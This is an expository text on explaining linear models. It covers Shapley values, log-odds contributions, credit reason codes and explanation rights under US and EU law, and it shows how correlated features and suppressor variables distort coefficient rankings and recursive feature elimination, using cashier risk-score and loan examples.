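Many explanation tools, including SHAP, use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. For a prediction, the participants are the features. You start with the average prediction, reveal the person's feature values one at a time, and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders.

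For the day cashier, revealing voids, refunds and shift in that order moves the expected score from 11.62 to 13.62, then 12.42, then 12.3. In the reverse order, it moves from 11.62 to 11.5, then 10.3, then 12.3. Voids add 2.0 points both times. The order makes no difference in a linear model with independent features, because one feature's value doesn't help predict another's and no feature changes another's effect. Each feature's Shapley value therefore equals its contribution, so 28 features need 28 multiplications instead of an average over all 28! possible orders.

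If voids counted double for night cashiers, the model would no longer be a plain weighted sum. The change from revealing voids would depend on whether the shift was already known, so you would have to average over the orders. Correlated features cause a different problem, because revealing one value changes what you should expect the others to be. Some versions of Shapley values leave out this effect and still give the simple contributions for a linear model. Others include it and divide the credit differently, as in the body mass index example from Chen and colleagues.

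### Yes-or-no predictions

When the target is yes or no, such as whether a borrower repays, the usual linear method is *logistic regression*. It adds up the weighted features as before, but the total is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. So the contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentage points.

Rousseeuw fitted such a model to 1,000 German loan applications. One invented applicant is a 55-year-old woman who wants to borrow 6,000 over 36 months to buy a used car. The average log-odds is 0.96, which corresponds to a 72% chance of success. Her contributions are:

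- purpose of the loan: +1.03
- age: +0.42
- interest rate: +0.24
- sex: +0.14
- number of people responsible for repaying: +0.03
- amount: −0.25
- length of the loan: −0.47

They add up to 1.13, so her log-odds is 2.09 and her predicted chance of success is 89%.

The loan's purpose contributes 1.03, which multiplies the odds by e^1.03, or about 2.8, regardless of the order in which you add the contributions. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A contribution of 1.03 raises a probability of 50% to 74%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. Even for this applicant, purpose adds about 16 points if you add it first and 15 if you add it last.

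The log-odds contributions give the correct order of the reasons, because a larger contribution always moves the probability further in its direction from the same starting point. Someone who only needs the top three reasons can therefore skip the conversion to probabilities. Giving a percentage for each reason would require either stating the order in which the contributions are added or calculating Shapley values on the probabilities.

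### The predictions plot

Few managers would want to read a column of log-odds. Rousseeuw's *predictions plot* shows the same information graphically. Each feature gets a vertical line, and all the lines share one scale for the contributions, so features with larger effects are visibly more spread out. The features are ordered from left to right by spread. Each line shows how the feature's contributions are distributed, with labels in the feature's own units, such as months or years of age. An arrow shows whether higher values raise or lower the prediction. The rightmost line shows the total.

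To explain one case, the plot marks that person's position on every line, in red if the contribution is above average and in blue if it is below. The first applicant in the German data is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short-term loan to buy a television. The interest rate is high, so its mark is blue. All her other marks are red, and her predicted chance of success is over 90%.

For the night cashier, the plot would show two marks in the middle of their lines and the night shift mark far from the bar where nine tenths of the cashiers fall. A manager could see how many points night shift added and also how few colleagues share that contribution, which a list of the three contributions wouldn't show.

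In the staircase version, each line starts where the previous contribution ended, so the reader can follow the addition to the final score. Rousseeuw considers the choice between the two versions a matter of taste, but notes that the staircase looks busier and depends more on the order of the features. The basic version is probably the better default for most managers, though Rousseeuw did not test either version on readers.

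Rousseeuw also raises the risk that people will use an explanation to game the model. The second applicant in the data is a young man with a predicted chance of 48%. After seeing his plot, he might be tempted to say that he wants the money for a used car, ask for a shorter loan and have his mother fill in the form. The applicant would then be the 55-year-old woman with the 89% chance. These changes don't make repayment more likely if he is still the one paying. The plot also shows that the model favours women, so a bank that used the plot would be giving customers evidence of sex discrimination.

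### Reason codes for credit scores

Lenders gave reasons of this kind long before explanation methods for machine learning became popular. A traditional credit *scorecard* assigns points for each feature and adds them up, with more points for a longer credit history, for example. When a lender turns someone down, the software compares the applicant's points on each feature with a reference and sorts the features by the shortfall. The largest shortfalls become *reason codes*, which are numbered standard phrases such as "length of credit history is too short" or "too many recent enquiries".

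These are contributions with the sign reversed, because a high credit score is good. They also depend on the reference point. Some scorecards measure how far each feature falls short of its maximum points, which corresponds to the best possible record in the cashier example. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit applications, a lender may instead use the average of all applicants or the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

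Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both follow the rule. If each cashier had a right to two reasons, the night cashier would be given refunds and voids if compared with the best possible record, but night shift and refunds if compared with the group just below the threshold.

Reason codes leave out the size of each shortfall and everything that counted in the applicant's favour. An applicant can't tell whether the top reason lowered the score by 5 points or 50, or whether fixing it would have changed the decision.

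### What the law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be features that the system scored. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but according to its commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. These credit rules don't apply to an employer that calculates a cashier's risk score from its own sales records.

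The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is less specific about the method but covers more than credit. Since May 2018, it has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a judgment of 27 February 2025, summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

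According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the company has to describe which personal data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not sufficient. A retailer that sent a cashier a formula with 28 coefficients would probably fail this test, even though the formula fully describes how the score is calculated. Contributions come much closer to passing it. SCL also reports that it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the day cashier with 12.3 points, one void fewer would have given 11.8 and avoided the review. The contribution of +2.0 doesn't show this by itself, so a full answer might need both the contributions and the effect of different data.

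According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure it actually applied, including any discrepancy between the real result of its profiling and the one it gave the customer. This suggests that a list of reasons from a different, simpler model would not be enough.

The GDPR's rules mainly cover decisions made without real human involvement, so they may not apply when a store manager reads a risk score, looks at the cashier's record and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, provides a separate right for such cases. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of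 the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A formula whose rules were all written by people may not count as an AI system, so the Act might not cover the consultants' original cashier scores, but it would cover a model trained to imitate them.

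Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed and formally applies already, but it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the postponed rules for classifying a system as high-risk take effect. The regulation also exempts systems already in use by 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A retailer that installs a scoring system in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply.

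The duty of human oversight also doesn't apply yet. *Article 14*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe one. A list of contributions could help a manager see that the night cashier's high score is due entirely to the shift, but the manager would also need the authority to set the score aside.

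## What a coefficient means when inputs are correlated

A coefficient describes how the prediction changes when one feature changes and all the others stay the same. This is easy to imagine for voids and night shift, since a cashier can void one more item and still work the same hours. It is harder for the number of items a cashier sells and their total value, because few cashiers sell many more items for the same money. The model has a coefficient for that comparison even if the training records contain almost no examples of it.

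### Age and experience in the 1985 wage data

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a machine-learning library, uses survey data from 1985 on the wages of 534 people. It fits a linear model with almost no penalty to the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage. The coefficient is +0.055 for a year of education, +0.035 for a year of experience and −0.031 for a year of age. The tutorial reads these as dollars per hour, but because the target is a logarithm they are really percentages: about 13% more for education, 8% more for experience and 7% less for age. Yet a simple plot of wages against age slopes upwards.

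The coefficient for age compares people of different ages with the same education and experience, but the data contain hardly any such people. In the five records that the tutorial prints, age is exactly education plus experience plus 6. The sum of all 534 people's ages differs by only four years from the sum this formula gives. Whoever compiled the data seems to have calculated experience as the number of years since a person left school.

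These coefficients describe real people only when added together. Someone who works another year gains a year of experience and a year of age, for a total of +0.004, or about 1% more pay. Someone with an extra year of education and the same experience is also a year older, for a total of +0.024, or about 6% more pay.

Correlated inputs also make the ranking of inputs by importance unreliable. Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation gives about 0.43 for experience, −0.36 for age and 0.14 for education, so experience looks three times as important as education. Replacing age with education plus experience plus 6 hardly changes the predictions, but the scaled coefficients become 0.06 for education and 0.05 for experience.

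scikit-learn also refits the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the records. In some refits experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in others the signs are the other way round. The separate coefficients probably depend on the few records that break the rule, so leaving those out can change everything. When the tutorial drops age from the model, the coefficient for experience becomes much steadier and stays important in every refit.

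### The two-feature formulas

With two standardised features and a standardised target, least squares depends on only three correlations: r₁y and r₂y, between each feature and the target, and r₁₂, between the two features. The standardised coefficients β₁ and β₂ satisfy

r₁y = β₁ + r₁₂β₂

r₂y = β₂ + r₁₂β₁

So a feature's correlation with the target is its own coefficient plus a share of the other feature's coefficient. Solving the two equations gives

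β₁ = (r₁y − r₁₂r₂y) / (1 − r₁₂²)

and the same formula with 1 and 2 swapped for β₂. R² is β₁r₁y + β₂r₂y. If the features are uncorrelated, each coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the target.

In a model with two features, one coefficient can be negative even when both features correlate positively with the target and with each other. Allison (2022) first told a correspondent that such suppressor effects require correlations with inconsistent signs, but gives a counterexample in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*. The features have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the target and 0.60 with each other, and their coefficients are 0.44 and −0.06. A manager would read the minus sign as "more of this lowers the score", although people with more of the second feature have higher scores on average. The second feature also adds almost nothing to the model's accuracy, since R² is 0.1625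 with both features and 0.16 with the first alone.

The denominator, 1 − r₁₂², also determines how precise the coefficients are. For a given number of records and amount of unexplained variation, the variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to it. A correlation of 0.6 between the features multiplies the standard error by 1.25, a correlation of 0.95 by 3.2, and a correlation of 0.99 by 7.1. Making up for a correlation of 0.95 would take about ten times as many records.

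When two inputs are strongly correlated, the data offer few useful comparisons for separating their effects. If item count and sales value have a correlation of 0.95, then among cashiers with the same sales value, item count varies only 31% as much as it does among all cashiers. If both are normally distributed, only about one in 1,500 cashiers with an average sales value sells at least one standard deviation more items than average. The model therefore has to estimate the two effects from small differences between cashiers who are nearly alike.

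### How least squares, ridge and lasso divide the weight

Suppose an analyst draws three samples of 100 cashiers, about as many as an average region had in Yang and Borowczak's data. Item count and sales value have a correlation of 0.95 in each sample. Their correlations with the risk score differ slightly, by amounts that chance could easily produce. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with α set to 10 for ridge and 20 for lasso. Each cell lists item count first, then sales value.

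| Sample | Correlation with the score | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.31, 0.17 | 0.40, 0 |
| B | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.17, 0.31 | 0, 0.40 |
| C | 0.51, 0.47 | 0.65, −0.15 | 0.37, 0.11 | 0.41, 0 |

With least squares, item count is nine times as important as sales value in sample A and a ninth as important in sample B. In sample C, sales value has a negative coefficient. The sum of the two coefficients is 0.50 every time. This follows from the formulas, which one can rewrite as

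β₁ + β₂ = (r₁y + r₂y) / (1 + r₁₂)

β₁ − β₂ = (r₁y − r₂y) / (1 − r₁₂)

The sum of the two coefficients has a denominator of 1.95, so small errors in the inputs' correlations with the outcome stay small. The difference between the coefficients has a denominator of 0.05, which multiplies errors by 20, so a gap of 0.02 between those correlations becomes a gap of 0.4 between the coefficients.

Ridge adds α divided by the number of records, here 0.1, to both denominators. The sum of the coefficients barely changes, because its denominator goes from 1.95 to 2.05, but their difference shrinks to a third, because its denominator goes from 0.05 to 0.15. Ridge therefore pulls the coefficients of near-duplicates towards each other. For exact duplicates it splits the weight evenly, since two coefficients of 0.25 have a smaller sum of squares (0.125) than one of 0.5 (0.25). In the wage data, the ridge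 penalty selected by cross-validation was 10. The coefficients of age and experience were then both positive, smaller and steadier than before, and the predictions were about as good.

Lasso does not favor splitting weight between correlated features in this way. Its penalty is the same for one coefficient of 0.5 as for two of 0.25, so with exact duplicates the split depends on the software. With near-duplicates, a strong enough penalty leaves only the feature with the slightly higher correlation with the outcome. In scikit-learn's example, lasso dropped either age or experience from the wage model. The documentation warns that this choice is unstable and that a dropped feature may still be related to the outcome.

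Correlated inputs may explain some of the disagreement in the cashier study. Ridge's top two features were both measures of department sales, as one would expect if ridge had split a large weight between two similar columns. Lasso's list instead had the number of sales per day, which may have substituted for them.

Splitting a coefficient among correlated features can also push an important group of them off the list. Suppose a retailer has ten near-copies of sales volume with a combined coefficient of 0.5. Ridge gives each copy about 0.05, so a void count with a coefficient of 0.2 ranks above all ten, even though sales volume matters more.

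Removing correlated features one at a time doesn't show how much they contribute together. In sample A, R² is 0.25 with both sales features, 0.25 without sales value, and 0.23 without item count. Each looks dispensable on its own, but a retailer that stopped collecting both would lose everything they contribute to the predictions.

It is better to treat such features as one. You can add each cashier's contributions from item count and sales value, then take the standard deviation of the sums, as Rousseeuw does for the columns of a category. The least-squares results for the three samples are then 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Individual reasons also become easier to understand. A cashier who is one standard deviation above average on both features gets +0.65 and −0.15 in sample C, and might reasonably ask why selling higher-value goods counts in their favour when selling more items counts against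 them. The combined contribution is +0.50 in every sample. Someone still has to decide which features belong together, which is easy for two measures of sales but harder for, say, voids and refunds.

### Suppressor variables

More data would steady the coefficients in that table, but a suppressor variable, such as the patient's age in the earlier blood pressure example, can have a large coefficient however many records there are. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) traces the idea to P. Horst, who noticed such variables in 1941 and named them for suppressing irrelevant variation in other features.

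Suppose a retailer predicts how much cash goes missing from each cashier's till. The number of voids has a correlation of 0.5 with the losses. The number of customers served has no correlation with the losses, but a correlation of 0.6 with voids, because busy cashiers make more corrections. The formulas give

β(voids) = 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.78

β(customers) = (0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.64 = −0.47

R² is 0.25 with voids alone and 0.39 with both features. The prediction equals 0.78 × (voids − 0.6 × customers), with both features in standard deviations. The term 0.6 × customers is the expected level of voids for a cashier who serves that many people, so the prediction depends only on how far voids are above or below that level. For a cashier who is 2 standard deviations above average in customers and 1.2 above in voids, the contributions are −0.94 and +0.94, which cancel.

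In these data, cashiers who serve many customers lose the same amount on average as those who serve few. A manager who saw only the ranked coefficients could still conclude that serving more customers makes a cashier less of a risk.

A pure suppressor can come first in a standardised ranking of three features, but not of two, because with two its coefficient is only r₁₂ times as large as the other one. Suppose that voids and refunds are each the sum of three independent parts with equal spread: the cashier's dishonesty (the target), how busy the till is, and chance. The third feature is busyness itself. The best linear prediction adds a third of voids to a third of refunds, then subtracts two thirds of busyness to cancel its effect on both. After standardising, the coefficients are 0.58 for voids, 0.58 for refunds and −0.67 for busyness, so busyness ranks first by size even though it is the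 only feature unrelated to dishonesty.

### Reporting covariances instead

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this argument about brain recordings, where the features are measurement channels. A surgeon who used a model's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus noise such as the heartbeat, and another records only the noise:

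x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, but only x₁ contains the signal.

In another of the paper's examples, the channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the informative channel. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the target, the other has 0.04, and the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. However, these are raw weights, and the channel with no signal varies much less than the informative one. If both were standardised, the channel with no signal would get less than half the weight of the informative one, so the example is less alarming for anyone who ranks standardised coefficients.

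They propose reporting the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which they call an *activation pattern*. Covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations. The weights specify how to combine the features into a prediction, while the pattern shows how strongly the predicted quantity appears in each feature. In the simplest example, the output is the signal, which does not covary with x₂, so the pattern value for x₂ is zero. For the till losses, the pattern values are −0.47 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0 for customers and 0.78 − 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.5 for voids.

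Those are the correlations the example started with. The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so a feature has the same covariance with the predictions as with the target. For least squares, the remedy is therefore the same as ignoring the model and measuring how each feature by itself relates to the target. With ridge, lasso or another kind of model, the two covariances can differ.

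Haufe and colleagues tested the remedy on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 records of 64 channels arranged in a square. They put the signal in the upper and lower left corners and a strong distractor in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regressions and measured how closely the weights and the patterns matched the true location of the signal, with 1 for a perfect match. The weights scored 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The patterns scored between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

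The covariance of each channel with the target did as well as the patterns, but the correlation scored only 0.87. The distractor increases the standard deviation of the channels in the upper left corner, which lowers their correlation with the target but not their covariance. This is a problem for the cashier data because voids and refund dollars have to be standardised before their covariances can be compared, and standardising turns covariances into correlations. Brain channels of one type have the same unit, so their covariances are already comparable.

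Brain researchers still use the method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) applies it to predictions made from connections between brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) reports only the sizes of the patterns, because their signs can still depend on the penalty, the correlations between sources and how the researchers label the classes. A manager would usually also want to know the direction.

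### Do other explanation methods avoid the problem?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically what popular methods do with a suppressor. They used two features with correlated noise, only one of which was related to the target, and the best possible linear classifier. These methods give the suppressor a non-zero importance:

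- the model's weights
- permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction
- SHAP, both when it treats the features as independent and when it takes their correlations into account
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision

The contributions to one person's score have the same property. Only the pattern and a few other methods gave the suppressor zero importance. One of these, FIRM, measures how much the average prediction varies with a feature's value. The proofs cover one linear problem in which the suppressor is completely unrelated to the target. Wilming and colleagues don't expect this to be true of real suppressors, and say it isn't clear how much importance a slightly informative one should get.

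*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, tested the methods on finite data, with 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths and again with 64 features and a distractor. It scored each method by how well its ranking separated the features related to the target from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, the pattern and FIRM came close to 1, SHAP did moderately well, and LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate with a strong signal, so good predictions did not make the explanations reliable by this standard.

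The pattern describes a whole linear model, not one person's prediction or a model with curves and interactions. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended it to both with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the complex one near the case in question, as LIME does.
2. Take real records and give more weight to those close to the case.
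3. Calculate the weighted covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of that output plus a penalty.

PatternLocal uses the model's output rather than the true target because using the target would explain the task instead of the model. In a small example with three features, the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, and the third feature contains only noise that also contaminates the other two. LIME and SHAP gave the noise feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

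Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images with known answers, and it usually beat the other methods. The exception was a task in which shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, the kind that creates suppressors. On that task, simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better. Those filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, whose edges are less clear. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned every method's settings against the known answers, but a retailer has no such answers. PatternLocal also needs enough representative records near each case, which may be hard to find for an unusual cashier. The approach is promising, but these results don't show that it works on business records.

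### Is weight on a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues consider it a false positive when a method gives importance to a suppressor. They argue that a method should list only features related to the outcome, because people assume this of any feature it lists.

One can reply that the model does use the number of customers. If a clerk enters it incorrectly, the predicted loss changes, and if the retailer deletes the column and refits the model, R² falls from 0.39 to 0.25. The pattern's value for customers is zero, so a retailer that used the pattern to decide which columns to stop collecting would drop this one and lose more than a third of the model's R². Allison likewise warns against choosing features by their separate correlations with the target, because a feature with a small correlation can have a large effect once the others are in the model.

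Haufe and colleagues, in their paper on formalization, question whether "using a feature" is a clear idea. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is statistically independent of it. The model x₁ + x₂ predicts y perfectly, so its output is also independent of x₂. If x₂ rises in the real world, x₁ falls by the same amount and the prediction stays the same. But if someone changes only the recorded value of x₂, the prediction changes. Whether the model "uses" x₂ depends on which of these changes we mean.

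The difference matters for a feature such as sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model may remove the influence of sex from another feature, so that the final score depends less on sex. A regulator who took the weight as proof of bias could be wrong. Still, two applicants whose records differ only in sex would get different scores, which an applicant could reasonably object to.

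The two sides are mostly addressing different questions out of the three that a short list can answer. The coefficient correctly shows what the model computes with. The pattern better shows which features carry information about the target, but only if that means information a feature has by itself. Once you know a cashier's voids, the number of customers does help you predict the losses, and the coefficient reflects this while the pattern doesn't. In their experiments, Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is related to the target by itself, so a method that described the model perfectly would lose points whenever the model relied on a suppressor.

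Neither the coefficient nor the pattern value shows what would change the outcome. Suppose the correlations are the same, but the features are now the crime rate around a store, which correlates at 0.5 with losses, and the number of security checks, which correlates at 0. Stores in high-crime areas carry out more checks, so the two features have a correlation of 0.6. The coefficients are again 0.78 and −0.47. This time −0.47 could be the real effect of the checks, which prevent losses but look useless because they are most frequent where crime is highest. In that case, a manager who relied on the pattern value of zero would cancel a programme that works. An exact zero would be a coincidence, but a small correlation could mislead in the same way.

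The correlations are identical in the two stories, so an analyst needs to know how stores work to distinguish a suppressor from a useful security measure. The analyst can at least print each feature's correlation with the target next to its coefficient, and look into any feature where the signs differ or where the coefficient is large but the correlation is small. The explanation for the till losses would fit on one line of the manager's list: "more voids than expected for the number of customers served".

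## How recursive feature elimination picks a subset

Ranking by coefficients fits the model once and sorts the features by their coefficients. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) drops the weakest feature, refits the model, and uses the new coefficients to choose the next feature to drop. If the features are correlated, the remaining coefficients can change a lot after each refit, so the two methods may select different subsets.

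Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, developed RFE to choose genes. They had measurements of 7,129 genes from 72 leukaemia patients and of 2,000 genes from 62 samples of colon tissue. They wanted a few genes that could distinguish two types of leukaemia, or cancerous tissue from normal tissue, because a test based on a few genes costs less and researchers can check each gene individually.

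### The algorithm

Guyon and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of records with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Put all the features on a list of survivors, and start an empty ranking.
2. Train the model on the survivors only.
3. Square the weight of each survivor.
4. Find the survivor with the smallest square.
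5. Put that feature at the front of the ranking, ahead of any already there.
6. Remove it from the list of survivors.
7. If any survivors remain, go back to step 2. Otherwise, output the ranking.

In region A of the cashier example, the standardised coefficients were 1.2 for refunds, 1.0 for voids and 0.36 for night shift. RFE drops night shift, then voids, then refunds, so its ranking is the same as the ranking by coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated, refitting a least-squares model doesn't change the remaining coefficients, so RFE adds nothing to that ranking.

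The ranking also gives a subset of every size: the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on. These subsets are *nested*, meaning each contains all the smaller ones. A manager who asks for three features instead of two gets the same two plus one more. This is convenient, but Guyon and colleagues point out that the best pair of features may not include the best single feature.

### Why the weights are squared

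Squaring removes the sign, but so would taking the absolute value, and the order would be the same. Guyon and colleagues square the weights because the square measures how much worse the model fits without the feature. Training minimises a cost, such as the sum of squared errors in least squares. At the minimum, a tiny change to a weight has almost no effect on the cost, and for a quadratic cost, the effect of a larger change grows with its square. Removing feature j means changing its weight from βⱼ to 0. If all the other weights stay fixed, then in least squares

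rise in squared error = βⱼ² × (sum of the squared values of feature j)

With standardised features, the sum of squared values is the same for every feature (n, the number of records), so removing the feature with the smallest squared weight worsens the fit least. Without standardising, RFE might drop refunds first just because the retailer recorded them in cents.

However, RFE doesn't keep the other weights fixed. It refits the model, and correlated features can take over much of the work of the one it dropped. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived the damage that remains after the other weights have adjusted. They were removing connections from neural networks, but for least squares their formula becomes

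rise in squared error = βⱼ² / [(XᵀX)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

X is the table of standardised feature values, with one row per record and one column per feature. The denominator is the jth diagonal entry of the inverse of XᵀX. The result equals nβⱼ²(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is again the share of feature j's variance that the other features account for. Removing a feature that the others can almost reproduce therefore worsens the fit only slightly, even if its weight is large.

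Suppose a model has three features. Item count and sales value have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a standardised coefficient of 0.25. Voids are uncorrelated with both and have a coefficient of 0.20. The target is also standardised, so the damage from removing a feature is measured as a fall in R².

| Feature | Coefficient | Fall in R², other coefficients fixed | Fall in R² after refitting |
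|---|---|---|---|
| Item count | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Sales value | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Voids | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

RFE drops the voids feature because it has the smallest coefficient, even though dropping either sales feature would have done less than a sixth as much damage. Dropping the feature with the smallest coefficient is guaranteed to do the least damage only when the features are uncorrelated, or at least when the other features explain an equal share of each one's variance.

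Hassibi and Stork found that removing a neural network's smallest weight can do permanent harm. They trained a network with nine weights to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on. When they removed the smallest weight, the network could no longer learn the task, even with more training. When they used their own formula to choose the weight, removing it did no harm in any case they tried. A linear model is easier to repair because refitting always finds the best weights for the remaining features, but refitting can't bring back a feature that RFE dropped.

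For least squares, the remedy takes no extra work. Apart from a common factor, nβⱼ²(1 − R²ⱼ) is the square of Bring's corrected coefficient, which ranks features in the same order as the t-statistic. An analyst who drops the feature with the smallest absolute t-statistic at each step therefore drops the one whose removal does the least harm. In the table, that would be one of the sales features.

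### Five features that are copies of two

Guyon and colleagues use an invented example to explain why refitting helps. A model has five features, of which two are copies of x1 and three are copies of x2. x1 and x2 are equally useful, and the model splits the weight of each evenly among its copies, as ridge regression does. The table shows one possible run of RFE, with the weights adding up to 1 at each step.

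| Fit | Weights of the x1 copies | Weights of the x2 copies | RFE drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | a copy of x2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | a copy of x2 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | a copy of x1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | x2 |
| 5 | 1 | none left | x1 |

An analyst who ranked the features once, by their weights in the first fit, would pick both copies of x1 and no copy of x2. RFE keeps one copy of each. If the target is x1 + x2, and the two are independent with equal variances, the analyst's pair gives an R² of 0.50 and RFE's pair gives an R² of 1.

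The final ranking is x1, x2, x1, x2, x2, but it could have been different because the second and fourth fits had ties. Guyon and colleagues list two other possible rankings, one of which starts with x2. All three rankings have one copy of each original in the first two places.

RFE doesn't always remove every redundant copy, though. In the previous section's example of ten near-copies of sales volume, ridge gave each copy a coefficient of about 0.05, compared with 0.2 for voids. As RFE drops the copies one by one, the coefficients of the remaining copies grow. With three copies left, each has a coefficient of about 0.17, and RFE drops another. With two left, each has about 0.25, so voids are the weakest feature and RFE drops them. The earlier table shows this case if the last two copies are item count and sales value.

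The manager would then get a list of two features that measure the same thing, with an R² of 0.24. Ranking the coefficients once would have selected voids and one measure of sales, with an R² of 0.28. Guyon and colleagues say that their method eliminates redundancy automatically, but this works only if the other useful features have large enough weights to stay in until one of the copies is dropped. Dropping the feature with the smallest t-statistic would have avoided the problem here, because removing either copy reduces the fit only slightly.

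### A case where RFE drops the best single feature

Some failures have nothing to do with how RFE measures damage. Suppose that the cash missing from a till is y = x1 + x2, where x1 is the part lost through voids and x2 is the part lost through refunds. x1 and x2 are independent, each with a variance of 1, so y has a variance of 2. A hurried count of the till gives a third feature, x3, which is y plus random noise with a variance of 0.5.

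With all three features, the model predicts y perfectly by giving x1 and x2 a weight of 1 and x3 a weight of 0. RFE drops x3 first, and the predictions stay perfect. The two remaining features are equally good, so which one it drops next is a matter of chance. Either way, the model left with one feature has an R² of 0.50, because that feature accounts for half the variance of y.

The hurried count, x3, would have been much better, although RFE ranks it last. Its covariance with y is 2, its variance is 2.5, and the variance of y is 2, so its R² alone is 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80. A manager who can look at only one feature should look at x3.

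RFE is a *greedy* method, meaning it makes the best choice at each step and never reverses it. Dropping x3 left the best two features, but x3 was the one to keep for a list of one. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives a similar example with two groups of records, in which backward elimination discards the feature that best separates the groups by itself. The t-statistic doesn't help in either case, because the dropped feature is useless while the other two are present.

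### What "ranked first by RFE" means

The feature that RFE ranks first is the one left after it removes all the others. At each step, RFE removed another feature whose weight was smaller or tied. The first-ranked feature isn't necessarily the best single predictor, as the till example shows, or the one with the largest coefficient in the full model. In the example with ten near-copies, the first-ranked feature had a coefficient of about 0.05 in the full model, while voids had 0.2.

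Guyon and colleagues warn that the top-ranked features aren't necessarily the most relevant individually. They write that only the whole subset is "optimal in some sense", and the cases above show that even this isn't always true. The top features are better interpreted together. In the five-copy example, the first- and third-ranked features contain exactly the same numbers, so the third adds no information to the first.

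Guyon and Elisseeff point out that a highly relevant feature can rank low because it is redundant. If a cashier's voids rank twentieth out of 28 features, a manager can't conclude that voids are unrelated to the risk score.

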